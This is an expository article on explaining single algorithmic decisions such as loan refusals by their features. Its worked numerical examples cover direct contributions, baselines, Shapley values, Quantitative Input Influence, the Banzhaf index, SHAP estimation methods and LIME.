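# Explaining a single algorithmic decision by its features: weights, direct effects and indirect effects

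## What it means to explain one classification by its features

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining which facts about a person led a computer program to a decision, such as refusing them a loan or a job, and how much each fact counted. The program is usually a classifier, which sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Each input it uses, such as income, is a feature. An attribution gives every feature a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. If a high score favours the applicant, a negative number means that the feature moved the prediction towards refusal.

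Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, mention using such a list to expose discrimination, find errors in the data held about a person, and learn what would have to change to get a different result. In the United States, a lender must also state the principal reasons for refusing credit, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

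### Process, model and classification

The question "Why did the computer refuse me?" can be about how people built the system, the system as it is now, or the one refusal. Waltl and Vogl (2018) distinguish these three meanings in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a legal informatics paper.

Transparency of the process concerns the developers' design decisions about which data to collect, how to prepare it and which settings to choose. Transparency of the model concerns whether a person can read and follow the internal rules of the trained classifier as a whole. Transparency of the classification concerns a single result. It requires explaining which features contributed to the decision, how much weight each one had, and whether a feature acted directly or by influencing other features.

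Waltl and Vogl rate six types of classifier on each kind of transparency, from one to four points. Decision trees, which apply a chain of simple tests, get four points on every kind. Neural networks get one point for the model and one for the classification. The model and classification ratings differ for two of the six types. A naïve Bayes classifier, which combines the probabilities attached to each feature as if the features were independent, gets two points for the model and three for the classification. A support vector machine, which separates the classes by a mathematically optimised boundary, gets two for the model and one for the classification. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they fit a point that Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*: a model that people can explain as a whole does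 not necessarily yield explainable individual decisions.

### A refused loan in numbers

An invented bank computes the following score for every applicant:

score = 50 + 2·x1 + 3·x2

Here x1 is the applicant's job tenure in years and x2 is income in thousands of euros. Both are measured from the average, so x1 = −3 means three years less than the average applicant. The bank approves a loan if the score reaches the threshold of 40. One applicant has x1 = −3 and x2 = −4, which gives a score of 50 − 6 − 12 = 32, so the bank refuses the loan.

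| Feature | Distance from the average | Weight in the model | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tenure (x1) | −3 years | 2 | −6 |
| Income (x2) | −4 thousand euros | 3 | −12 |
| Both | | | −18 |

Contributions are measured from a baseline, the prediction against which one compares a case. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that one must specify what an input should have been instead before asking how far it is responsible for an output. A common baseline is the average prediction. In the loan example that is 50, the score of an applicant with average tenure and average income. The two contributions add up to −18, which is the applicant's score of 32 minus the baseline of 50. Researchers call it efficiency, or sometimes completeness, when contributions add up to the difference from the baseline.

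The −6 and −12 are direct contributions because the model uses tenure and income themselves. For a model that adds up its features, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, calculate each contribution by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the value at a reference point. Nair and colleagues work at the bank Wells Fargo, and their models predict the probability that a borrower defaults, so a high number counts against the applicant, but the arithmetic is the same.

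A feature's weight is the same for every applicant, whereas its contribution also depends on the applicant's value for that feature. Income has the larger weight in the bank's formula, but it contributes nothing for an applicant with an average income. If that applicant has five years less tenure than average, tenure contributes −10 and accounts for the whole gap. Weights also change with the unit of measurement. If the bank recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight would fall from 3 to 0.003, but an income contribution of −12 would stay the same.

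Even in a model this simple, the formula alone does not explain a case. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, doubts that readers of an ordinary regression formula can easily see why one prediction is unusually high or low, and proposes a plot to help them. Molnar, in *Explain Individual Predictions*, adds that a feature's effect in one case makes sense only when compared with the spread of that feature's effects in other cases. For example, a contribution of −12 from income is unusually large if income rarely moves anyone's score by more than 5 points, but not if it often moves scores by 20.

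The same difference separates local interpretability, which explains one case, from global interpretability, which explains the whole model. A global explanation of the bank's model might include how much less accurate it would be without income, averaged over thousands of applicants. A regulator may need that figure, but the refused applicant cannot learn from it whether income worked for or against them. A feature that matters little on average can also decide an unusual case.

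### Causes in the computer and causes in the world

The bank's formula treats tenure and income as separate inputs, but in the example, staying in a job raises income. The expected income x2 is 2·x1, or 2,000 euros for each year of tenure. A causal graph shows such connections as arrows. Here, the arrows run from tenure to income, from tenure to the score and from income to the score.

Arrows matter because observing a value differs from setting it. Someone who learns that the applicant's tenure is x1 = −3 will also expect a low income, around x2 = −6, so the applicant's actual −4 is rather good for so short a tenure. An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a feature to a value from outside. If a bank clerk overwrites the tenure field with a value one year higher, the score rises by 2 points and the income field stays the same. If the applicant actually works another year, the score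 should rise by the same 2 points, plus an expected 6 from tenure's indirect effect through higher income.

Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, however the real features affect one another, and in their view this is the only causal knowledge that an attribution requires. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same distinction. Anyone with access to a system can change its inputs and observe the output, so causes inside a computer are much easier to establish than causes in nature. Such an experiment need not reveal anything about the world outside the computer. It is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the bank's program uses, but an applicant deciding whether to stay in a job for another year also needs to know how tenure affects income.

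Datta and colleagues use an invented example to show what intervening on a system's inputs can reveal. A moving company selects job applicants with software whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The software approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random one, the number of approved women does not change. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the hiring of women rises by 20%. So the software uses lifting ability but not gender, although gender correlates with its decisions. This can matter in court, where an employer may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

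Lifting ability is a proxy here, a feature that carries information about another attribute. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race. Datta and colleagues note that, because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An attribution of a score also doesn't measure how much evidence a feature adds about an applicant's risk. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) measures this separately. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a certain record default, and that the figure is 20% among those who also have a certain level of credit card use. Knowing the card use then raises the odds of default from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the card data add real evidence. But if late payments and recent credit inquiries already reveal the same financial stress, the card data may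 add very little, even if they make a large contribution to the model's score. The contribution describes how the model used the feature, which may repeat information already available from other features.

### The score and the decision

The applicant in the loan example asked why the loan was refused, and the answer can differ from an explanation of the score of 32. With an average income and the same short tenure, the applicant would score 44 and get the loan. With average tenure and the same low income, the score would be 38 and the loan would still be refused, even though tenure accounts for a third of the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

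The contributions also stay at −6 and −12 when the threshold moves, even though the explanation of the decision changes. If the bank approved at 35, either an average income or an average tenure would be enough. At 45, the applicant would need both.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use this gap to argue against explaining decisions by importance weights, their term for contributions in the sense used here. They prefer counterfactual explanations, which they define as sets of inputs where changing the whole set changes the decision but changing only part of it does not. In the loan example, with average values as the replacements, income alone is such a set. Tenure alone is not, because changing it leaves the decision the same, and neither is the pair, because changing income is enough to change the decision.

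One of their examples has three features, A1, A2 and A3, all equal to 1, and a system that acts when the score reaches 1:

score = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

The score is 22. A widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory gives A1 and A2 a contribution of 6 each and A3 a contribution of 10. But A3 cannot change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those alone already brings the score to 1.

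One fix is to attribute the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. The contributions then become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly gives A3 no role. But a system with the score A1·A2 has the same contributions, even though removing either A1 or A2 reverses its decision, while reversing the first system's decision requires removing both. The contributions are not wrong, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues grant that the methods do well at explaining predictions, which is their intended purpose. But a person cannot work out from the contributions what would have brought approval without also knowing the threshold and how the features combine.

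Looking only at whether one feature could reverse the decision can miss the influence that features have in combination. Datta and colleagues examined a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they tested, randomly replacing any one feature had no effect on the result. The features still mattered together, so an attribution needs some way to credit them for their combined influence.

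### Three choices behind an attribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee found in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features from the model and measuring what changes. The methods differ in which model behaviour they study, how they remove features, and how they summarise the results. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues combined them in new ways to obtain more than 60 further methods. Gradient methods fit this scheme less neatly because they use infinitely small changes to an input. They typically assign each feature the slope of the score, according to *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025). For the loan, those slopes would be 2 and 3, the model's own weights.

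Explaining a refused loan requires choosing whether to explain the score or the decision, and whether to compare the applicant with an average person or with someone who got the loan. If the comparison is with a successful applicant who has average tenure and x2 = −3, and who scores 41, the difference to explain is now −9, of which tenure contributes −6 and income −3. Tenure has become the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same reversal in simulated credit data, where one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use contributed most when the comparison was with people who had passed with more similar payment histories.

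The right comparison depends on the question. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation of a refusal should compare the applicant with someone just above the approval line, because the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses members of the advantaged group as the baseline, to test whether a candidate would have fared differently as one of them. The paper also argues that an average baseline could show bias in a decision that used no protected information. That seems mistaken when the audit only replaces inputs, because a model that doesn't use a feature gives the same output whatever the feature's value.

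Most models cannot compute a score with a value missing, so a method that leaves out a feature has to put another value in its place. If the average income replaces the applicant's, the score rises from 32 to 44, so the actual income lowered it by 12 points. If the replacement is instead the income that people with such a short tenure usually have, x2 = −6, the score falls to 26, so the actual income raised it by 6 points. Whether the income counts for or against the applicant therefore depends on the replacement value.

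Finally, a method needs a rule for dividing joint effects between features. The bank's formula has no joint effects, which is why the −6 and −12 were easy to find. Nair and colleagues show that the difficulty arises when a model multiplies two features together, since the product belongs to neither feature alone. For two features, they measure the effect of changing one with the other held at the applicant's value, measure it again with the other held at the reference value, and average the two results. The Shapley value extends this averaging to any number of features.

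Sharing a joint effect equally between factors can hide what an applicant most needs to know. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Equal sharing gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter listing two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, and if the entry for credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score does not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter.

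## Dividing one score among the features: Shapley values and input influence

Suppose the bank adds a rule: applicants whose tenure and income are both below average lose another 10 points. The applicant with x1 = −3 and x2 = −4 now scores 50 − 6 − 12 − 10 = 22. An applicant with average tenure and income still scores 50 and serves as the baseline, so the contributions have to divide a gap of −28. (The average of all scores would be a slightly different baseline, because it falls below 50 once some applicants incur the penalty.)

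Tenure still accounts for −6 and income for −12, but the last 10 points come from their combination. This causes a difficulty when one replaces the average applicant's values with the real applicant's values one at a time.

| Values known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Tenure only | 44 |
| Income only | 38 |
| Both | 22 |

If tenure comes first, the score falls from 50 to 44 and then to 22, so tenure gets −6 and income gets −22. If income comes first, income gets −12 and tenure gets −16. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole penalty, and nothing in the bank's formula favours either order. Averaging the two orders gives −11 for tenure and −17 for income, which splits the penalty equally between them.

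### The Shapley value

Averaging over orders is the idea behind the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of a group of players. Here the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. A set of features whose values are known is called a coalition. The value function, written v, assigns an expected prediction to each coalition, as the table does for the loan. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

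φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the weight of S, which is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known in addition to S. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, the two single-feature coalitions have 1/6 each, and the pair has 1/3. Every coalition size has the same total weight.

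Splitting every joint effect equally among the features that produce it gives the same numbers. For tenure, that is −6 plus half of −10, or −11. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to the economist John Harsanyi.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four requirements, or axioms, together. The loan satisfies all of them:

| Axiom | Requirement | In the loan |
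|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline | −11 − 17 = 22 − 50 |
| Symmetry | Features with the same effect on every coalition get the same contribution | Each gets −5 of the penalty |
| Null player | A feature with no effect on any coalition gets zero | An unused phone number would get 0 |
| Linearity | If two value functions are added, so are the contributions | −6 − 5 = −11 and −12 − 5 = −17 |

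*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof that the rule is unique. It starts with games that, like the penalty, have a nonzero value only when every member of a particular group takes part. Players outside the group get nothing by the null player axiom, members get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency fixes the total, so only one division is possible. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity the division is unique for all other games too.

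Linearity is the most disputed of the four. Datta and colleagues think it makes little intuitive sense for measuring influence, because multiplying the measured quantity by a constant would multiply every influence by the same constant. That objection seems weak for a score, because if the bank doubled all its scores, the gap would double to −56, and efficiency alone would require the total of the contributions to double.

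Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that satisfies every axiom except linearity. It gives null players nothing and divides the whole gap equally among the other features. In the bank's original formula, it would give tenure and income −9 each, instead of −6 and −12. So linearity makes the contributions match the formula when a model adds up its features.

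Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative when a model multiplies features. Suppose a prediction is the product of three independent features that each average zero. If their values are 1, 2 and 10, the prediction is 20 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 6.67. Equal shares are defensible, since the expected prediction is zero unless all three values are known. But if each feature usually varies by about 1, a value of 10 is extremely unusual, and nobody could tell that from its Shapley value.

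### SHAP and the limits of uniqueness

The best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that consist of a baseline plus one number for each known feature, and showed that six existing methods had this form. They then asked for three properties:

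- Local accuracy: the same requirement as efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same for every coalition, its contribution must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties. They relied on a theorem by the mathematician Peyton Young, who had replaced linearity and the null player axiom with a requirement much like consistency. Datta and colleagues also prefer Young's version. They argue that if gender had a consistently larger effect on one loan application than on another, the reports on the two applications should show that difference.

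Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee believed they could derive from consistency. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. A method that always adds the features in the same order has all three properties, yet it can treat interchangeable features differently. If the value is 0 with no feature known, 1 with either feature and 3 with both, this method gives the first feature 1 and the second 2. The theorem holds once symmetry is added. This doesn't change the values SHAP produces, but it changes the argument for them, because the three properties alone would also allow a division of −6 and −22 in the loan example.

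A larger problem is that the theorem doesn't apply directly to prediction models. In a game, the earnings of each group of players are given, but for a model, someone first has to choose a replacement for each unknown value. The theorem applies only after that choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several versions of the Shapley value that researchers have used to explain models. They argue that these versions give such different results that the claim of uniqueness is meaningless.

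The axioms also apply to the value function, not the model. A feature that the model never uses is a null player if the missing values are drawn independently of the known ones, but it can get a large contribution if they are drawn conditional on the known ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method, but their general-purpose algorithm draws the values independently.

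Uniqueness also does not show that an average over orders answers the applicant's question. With the penalty in place, raising the applicant's tenure to the average would add 16 points if income stayed low, and 6 points if income had already reached the average. Tenure's contribution of −11 matches neither change. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that each step in each order answers a particular "why this rather than that?" question, and that it is not clear that averaging the answers gives a sensible summary.

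Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one task, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. In another, 52 people divided a 5-dollar prize among three men who had answered five, four and zero questions correctly. The size of the prize depended on the best result among the three. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with two other attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT.

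For the prize, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, which many people would find fair. For the patient with both symptoms, they are +1 for each symptom. Yet curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5, and nobody could predict that from the two values. People's agreement that a division is fair is therefore only limited evidence that it helps them predict the effect of a change.

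### Quantitative Input Influence

A year before SHAP, Datta and colleagues used the Shapley value in a framework called Quantitative Input Influence, or QII. QII starts with a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a classifier approves a particular person, the share of women it approves, or the difference between two groups' approval rates.

As in the moving company example, to measure one input's influence, an analyst replaces it with a random value from the data, drawn independently of the person's other inputs, and records how much the quantity of interest changes. When that quantity is the result the person received, the input's influence is the probability that a random replacement changes the result.

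Replacing one input at a time is not enough when inputs matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues imagine a classifier that selects only older people with high incomes. For a young person with a low income, replacing either input alone does not change the decision, but replacing both might. QII therefore also measures the influence of a set of inputs by replacing them all together with values that occur together in the data. An input's marginal influence is the extra change from adding it to a set that the analyst is already replacing. The Shapley value is the average of this marginal influence over all the orders in which inputs can be added.

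QII also allows fixed replacements, such as the average applicant's values. In the loan example, with these replacements and the score as the quantity of interest, income alone has an influence of 22 − 44 = −22 and tenure alone has 22 − 38 = −16. Their joint influence is −28 rather than the sum of the two, −38, because each separate figure includes the whole penalty. Once income has been replaced, also replacing tenure raises the score by only 6 more points, so tenure's marginal influence is −6. The average of −16 and −6 is −11, as before. Removing features one by one goes through the same orders in reverse.

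When the quantity of interest is the decision, however, income gets all the influence and tenure gets none, because even with the penalty, an average income alone would still reverse the refusal and an average tenure alone would not.

Datta and colleagues tried QII on two hypothetical applications with real data. The first was the income classifier mentioned earlier, trained on US census data. Marital status had the most influence on average, followed by occupation. The second used a survey of young Americans to predict a history of arrests, as a stand-in for predictive policing. There, a history of drug use had the most influence on average, followed by gender.

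They also tested whether the measure responds to discrimination they had created themselves. They assigned people postcodes at random and made some postcodes discriminatory, so that everyone from the protected group who lived there automatically got a negative result. As the share of such postcodes grew, gender's influence on the income classifier's results rose almost in a straight line, while marital status's influence fell. This is good evidence that QII detects direct use of an input. In a separate test, the researchers removed gender from the inputs, and its influence was exactly zero.

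#### Reports on three people

The reports on individuals use Shapley values and explain a decision forest, which combines many decision trees.

Mr. X is 23, has never married, left school after the 11th grade and works in craft and repair. The classifier put him in the low-income group even though he had capital gains of 14,344 dollars, and only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above 10,000 dollars have low incomes. Datta and colleagues suggest that he might blame his ethnicity or his country of origin, Vietnam. According to his report, the inputs that most influenced the result were marital status, relationship and education. "Relationship" records a person's position in the household, so it overlaps with marital status, and the combined weight of the two probably matters more than the exact split between them.

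Mr. Y is 27 and had even larger capital gains, of 41,310 dollars, but the classifier also predicted a low income for him. In his report, the most influential input is his occupation, in farming and fishing. His education has little importance, even though it ended at preschool and looks like the obvious reason for the prediction. A plausible guess about why a classifier made a prediction can be wrong.

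Mr. Z, from the arrests data, was born in 1984 and has no history of drug use or smoking, which are both strong indicators of arrest. The classifier still predicted that he had been arrested. The most influential inputs were his race (recorded as Black), age and gender. Because QII varies each input independently of the others, Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier was actively using race, not merely something correlated with it. It could do so because they had supplied race as an input, but the prediction alone would not have revealed this.

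### The Banzhaf index

QII can also use the Banzhaf index to combine marginal influences. Like the Shapley value, this index has long been used to measure voting power. In *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University article about QII, Yair Zick compares influence to power in American presidential elections, where California and Texas matter because they have many votes, and Pennsylvania and Ohio matter because they can swing the result. Such indices account for both kinds of power.

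The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. When there are many features, most coalitions contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf index mostly measures what a feature adds when about half of the others are known. With two features, both methods use the same weights, so the loan contributions stay at −11 and −17.

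With three features, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index can differ. Suppose a penalty of 12 points applies only when tenure, income and savings are all below average. The Shapley value gives each feature −4. The Banzhaf index gives each −3, because adding a feature triggers the penalty for only one of the four coalitions of the other two. The Banzhaf contributions add up to −9, so efficiency fails and 3 points of the penalty are left unexplained.

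The Banzhaf index does have an advantage over the Shapley value when an analyst merges two features. If the bank treats income and savings as one feature called "finances", that feature's Banzhaf index is −6, the sum of the indices for income and savings. Its Shapley value is also −6, but the separate Shapley values for income and savings add up to −8. Merging them also changes tenure's Shapley value from −4 to −6, although the applicant and the score are the same. Shapley values therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the data into features, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine that choice.

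*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses a link between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. In the three-feature example, if each of the other two features is known with probability p, making tenure known changes the expected score by −12·p². At p = 1/2 this change is −3, the Banzhaf index. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, it is −4, the Shapley value.

Datta and colleagues also describe the Deegan-Packel index, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. It takes the smallest sets of features that can produce an outcome and divides each set's credit equally among its members. It is therefore close to the counterfactual explanations that Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer. Datta and colleagues regard the choice between such measures as a modelling decision, and use the Shapley value in their own reports.

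### Computing the contributions

The loan needs only four scores, one for each coalition. Each additional feature doubles that number, so 20 features require more than a million scores and 30 require more than a billion. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Programs therefore either estimate the values or use the structure of a particular type of model.

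#### Sampling and regression

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the features. For each order, a program makes the features known one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each feature's changes over all the sampled orders. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

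Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples, which they calculated would give a less than 5% chance of an estimate being off by more than 0.01. On an ordinary computer in 2016, an individual report with Shapley values took about 7 seconds for logistic regression, 8 for a decision tree and 9 for a decision forest. It took about 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, because each prediction required many distance calculations. The running time depended mainly on how quickly the model could make predictions. For each model, the Banzhaf index took about as long as Shapley values.

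Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets more out of each prediction by turning the problem into a regression. It looks for a baseline and a set of contributions whose sums come as close as possible to the values of all the coalitions. The sums must match exactly when no feature is known and when all are known. For the other coalitions, the method minimises the squared errors, with the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

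where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. In the loan, the two contributions must add up to −28. The remaining coalitions have scores of 44 and 38 and equal weights. Contributions of −11 and −17 give 39 and 33 instead, missing each score by 5 points, and no other pair with the right total has a smaller squared error.

With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show most clearly what a single feature does, either almost alone or when almost all the others are already included. With these weights, a regression over all coalitions yields the exact Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP approximates them from a sample of coalitions. Each sampled coalition helps to estimate every feature's contribution, so Lundberg and Lee needed fewer predictions to reach similar accuracy than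 with random orders.

Later programs improved this by always sampling a coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of the two. In the loan example, the score with only tenure known minus the score with only income known is 44 − 38 = 6, and the score with both known minus the score with neither is −28. Tenure's contribution is half of −28 + 6, or −11, and income's is half of −28 − 6, or −17. Anything that raises the scores of a coalition and its complement equally has no effect on the result, so an estimator can ignore it.

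Their method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important joint effects, then runs a regression on the part that matters. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, allowing about 100 evaluations per feature. On crime data with 101 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 for random orders, 0.75 for an improved version of Kernel SHAP and 0.13 for OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank, although another estimator, RegressionMSR, was more accurate on a text classifier and an image classifier. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) addresses memory as well as accuracy, with an algorithm whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of features. The algorithm also covers the Banzhaf index.

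#### Exact methods for particular models

For a linear model with independent features, sampling is unnecessary. Lundberg and Lee's Linear SHAP is the same calculation that gave −6 and −12 for the bank's original formula. They also proposed a fast method for models that take the maximum of their inputs, and Deep SHAP, which approximates the contributions in a neural network by passing them backwards through its layers. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other models that have exact methods, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers models that add up products of single-feature terms and keeps the error within a limit that the user sets.

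The most important exact methods are for decision trees, which banks and other businesses use widely. Lundberg and other colleagues developed the first of them, Tree SHAP, after the 2017 paper. A tree's prediction depends on which leaf, or end point, a case reaches, and whether it reaches a given leaf depends only on the tests along the path to that leaf. Because Shapley values are linear, a program can divide each leaf's value among the features separately and add up the results.

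*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives an example of a leaf with a value of 4, for people under 55 with blood sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The person whose result is being explained is 35, with blood sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The reference values are 60 for age, 80 for blood sugar and 180 for cholesterol. A mixture of the two reaches the leaf only if it has the person's age and the reference blood sugar. If age is changed from the reference value to the person's value first, it adds 4, and changing blood sugar then subtracts 4. If blood sugar is changed first, neither change has any effect. Averaging over the two orders gives contributions of +2 for age and −2 for blood sugar. Cholesterol gets zero because both the person's value and the reference value are below 210.

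The original Tree SHAP's running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, but it does not double with every added feature. Its most widely used version estimates the effect of a missing feature from the number of training cases that went down each branch. Wettenstein and colleagues note that this version can produce different explanations for two equivalent trees, and that people use it mainly because it is fast. The alternative, which takes missing values from a set of background cases, used to be much slower. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm handled 3 million cases with 127 features and 5 million background cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

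Wettenstein and colleagues used the link between the Banzhaf and Shapley values to speed up the branch-counting version. In a tree, a feature's expected effect is a polynomial in the probability p. Their program calculates the effect at eight fixed values of p and takes a weighted average, instead of working through coalitions. In their tests, the result was as accurate as the computer's number format allowed. On 12 test models, the program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor. They have merged it into XGBoost, a popular library for building tree models. The standard SHAP software already uses XGBoost for this calculation, so its users get the faster method without changing their code.

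## Explaining one decision with a local linear model or with gradients

A Shapley value averages the effects of replacing a feature with its baseline value. Another way to explain a score is to measure its slope around the applicant, which is the amount the score rises when one feature rises by one unit. LIME estimates slopes, or something close to them, from the model's scores for many altered copies of a case. Gradient methods calculate slopes from the model itself.

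### Slopes and contributions

In the bank's original formula, the slopes are 2 for tenure and 3 for income. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's difference from the baseline gives the contributions of −6 and −12.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. After ten years, a dollar in the first is worth 1.05 dollars and a dollar in the second is worth 10. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that new money would earn more in the second. But if someone put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

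For the refused applicant, the slope is how much another year of tenure would add to the score, and the contribution is how much the short tenure lowered it. The labels "local" and "global" don't help distinguish the two, because Ancona and colleagues call slopes local and contributions global, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by imitating it with a simple model that only has to be accurate near one case. It works as follows:

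1. Describe the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by randomly leaving out some parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Query the classifier for its prediction on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Select a small number of parts, K, and fit a linear model to the weighted predictions.
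6. Read off the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πx(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² and πx(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f is the classifier, z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of parts present in it. L adds up the squared errors of the simple model g, and Ω penalises complexity. In the standard version, Ω is infinite if g uses more than K parts. Because an exact search for the best K parts would take too long, LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. The weight πx depends on the distance D and on the kernel width σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows.

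Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post revealed a problem that was not apparent from the accuracy figure. It included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

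#### How the kernel width changes the answer

In the loan example, the parts can be the applicant's tenure and income, and leaving one out can mean replacing it with the average. There are then only four different copies. With the bank's original formula, a linear model fits all four exactly, so the coefficients are −6 and −12 for any kernel width. (They are already contributions, because switching a feature from absent to present covers its whole distance from the baseline.)

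This agreement no longer holds with the 10-point penalty for having both low tenure and low income. Suppose LIME samples the four copies equally often, gives the unaltered copy a weight of 1, and gives the copy with both features replaced the square of the weight it gives each copy with one feature replaced.

| Kernel | Weight with one feature replaced | Tenure | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
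| Very wide | 1 | −11 | −17 | −28 |
| Medium | 1/4 | −14 | −20 | −34 |
| Very narrow | Almost 0 | −16 | −22 | −38 |

The very wide kernel gives the Shapley values. As the kernel narrows, the copy with both features replaced gets less weight, and each coefficient approaches the effect of replacing that feature alone, which includes the whole penalty. Only the coefficients in the top row add up to the real gap of −28. Kernel SHAP avoids choosing a kernel width by fixing the weights so that the coefficients are always the Shapley values.

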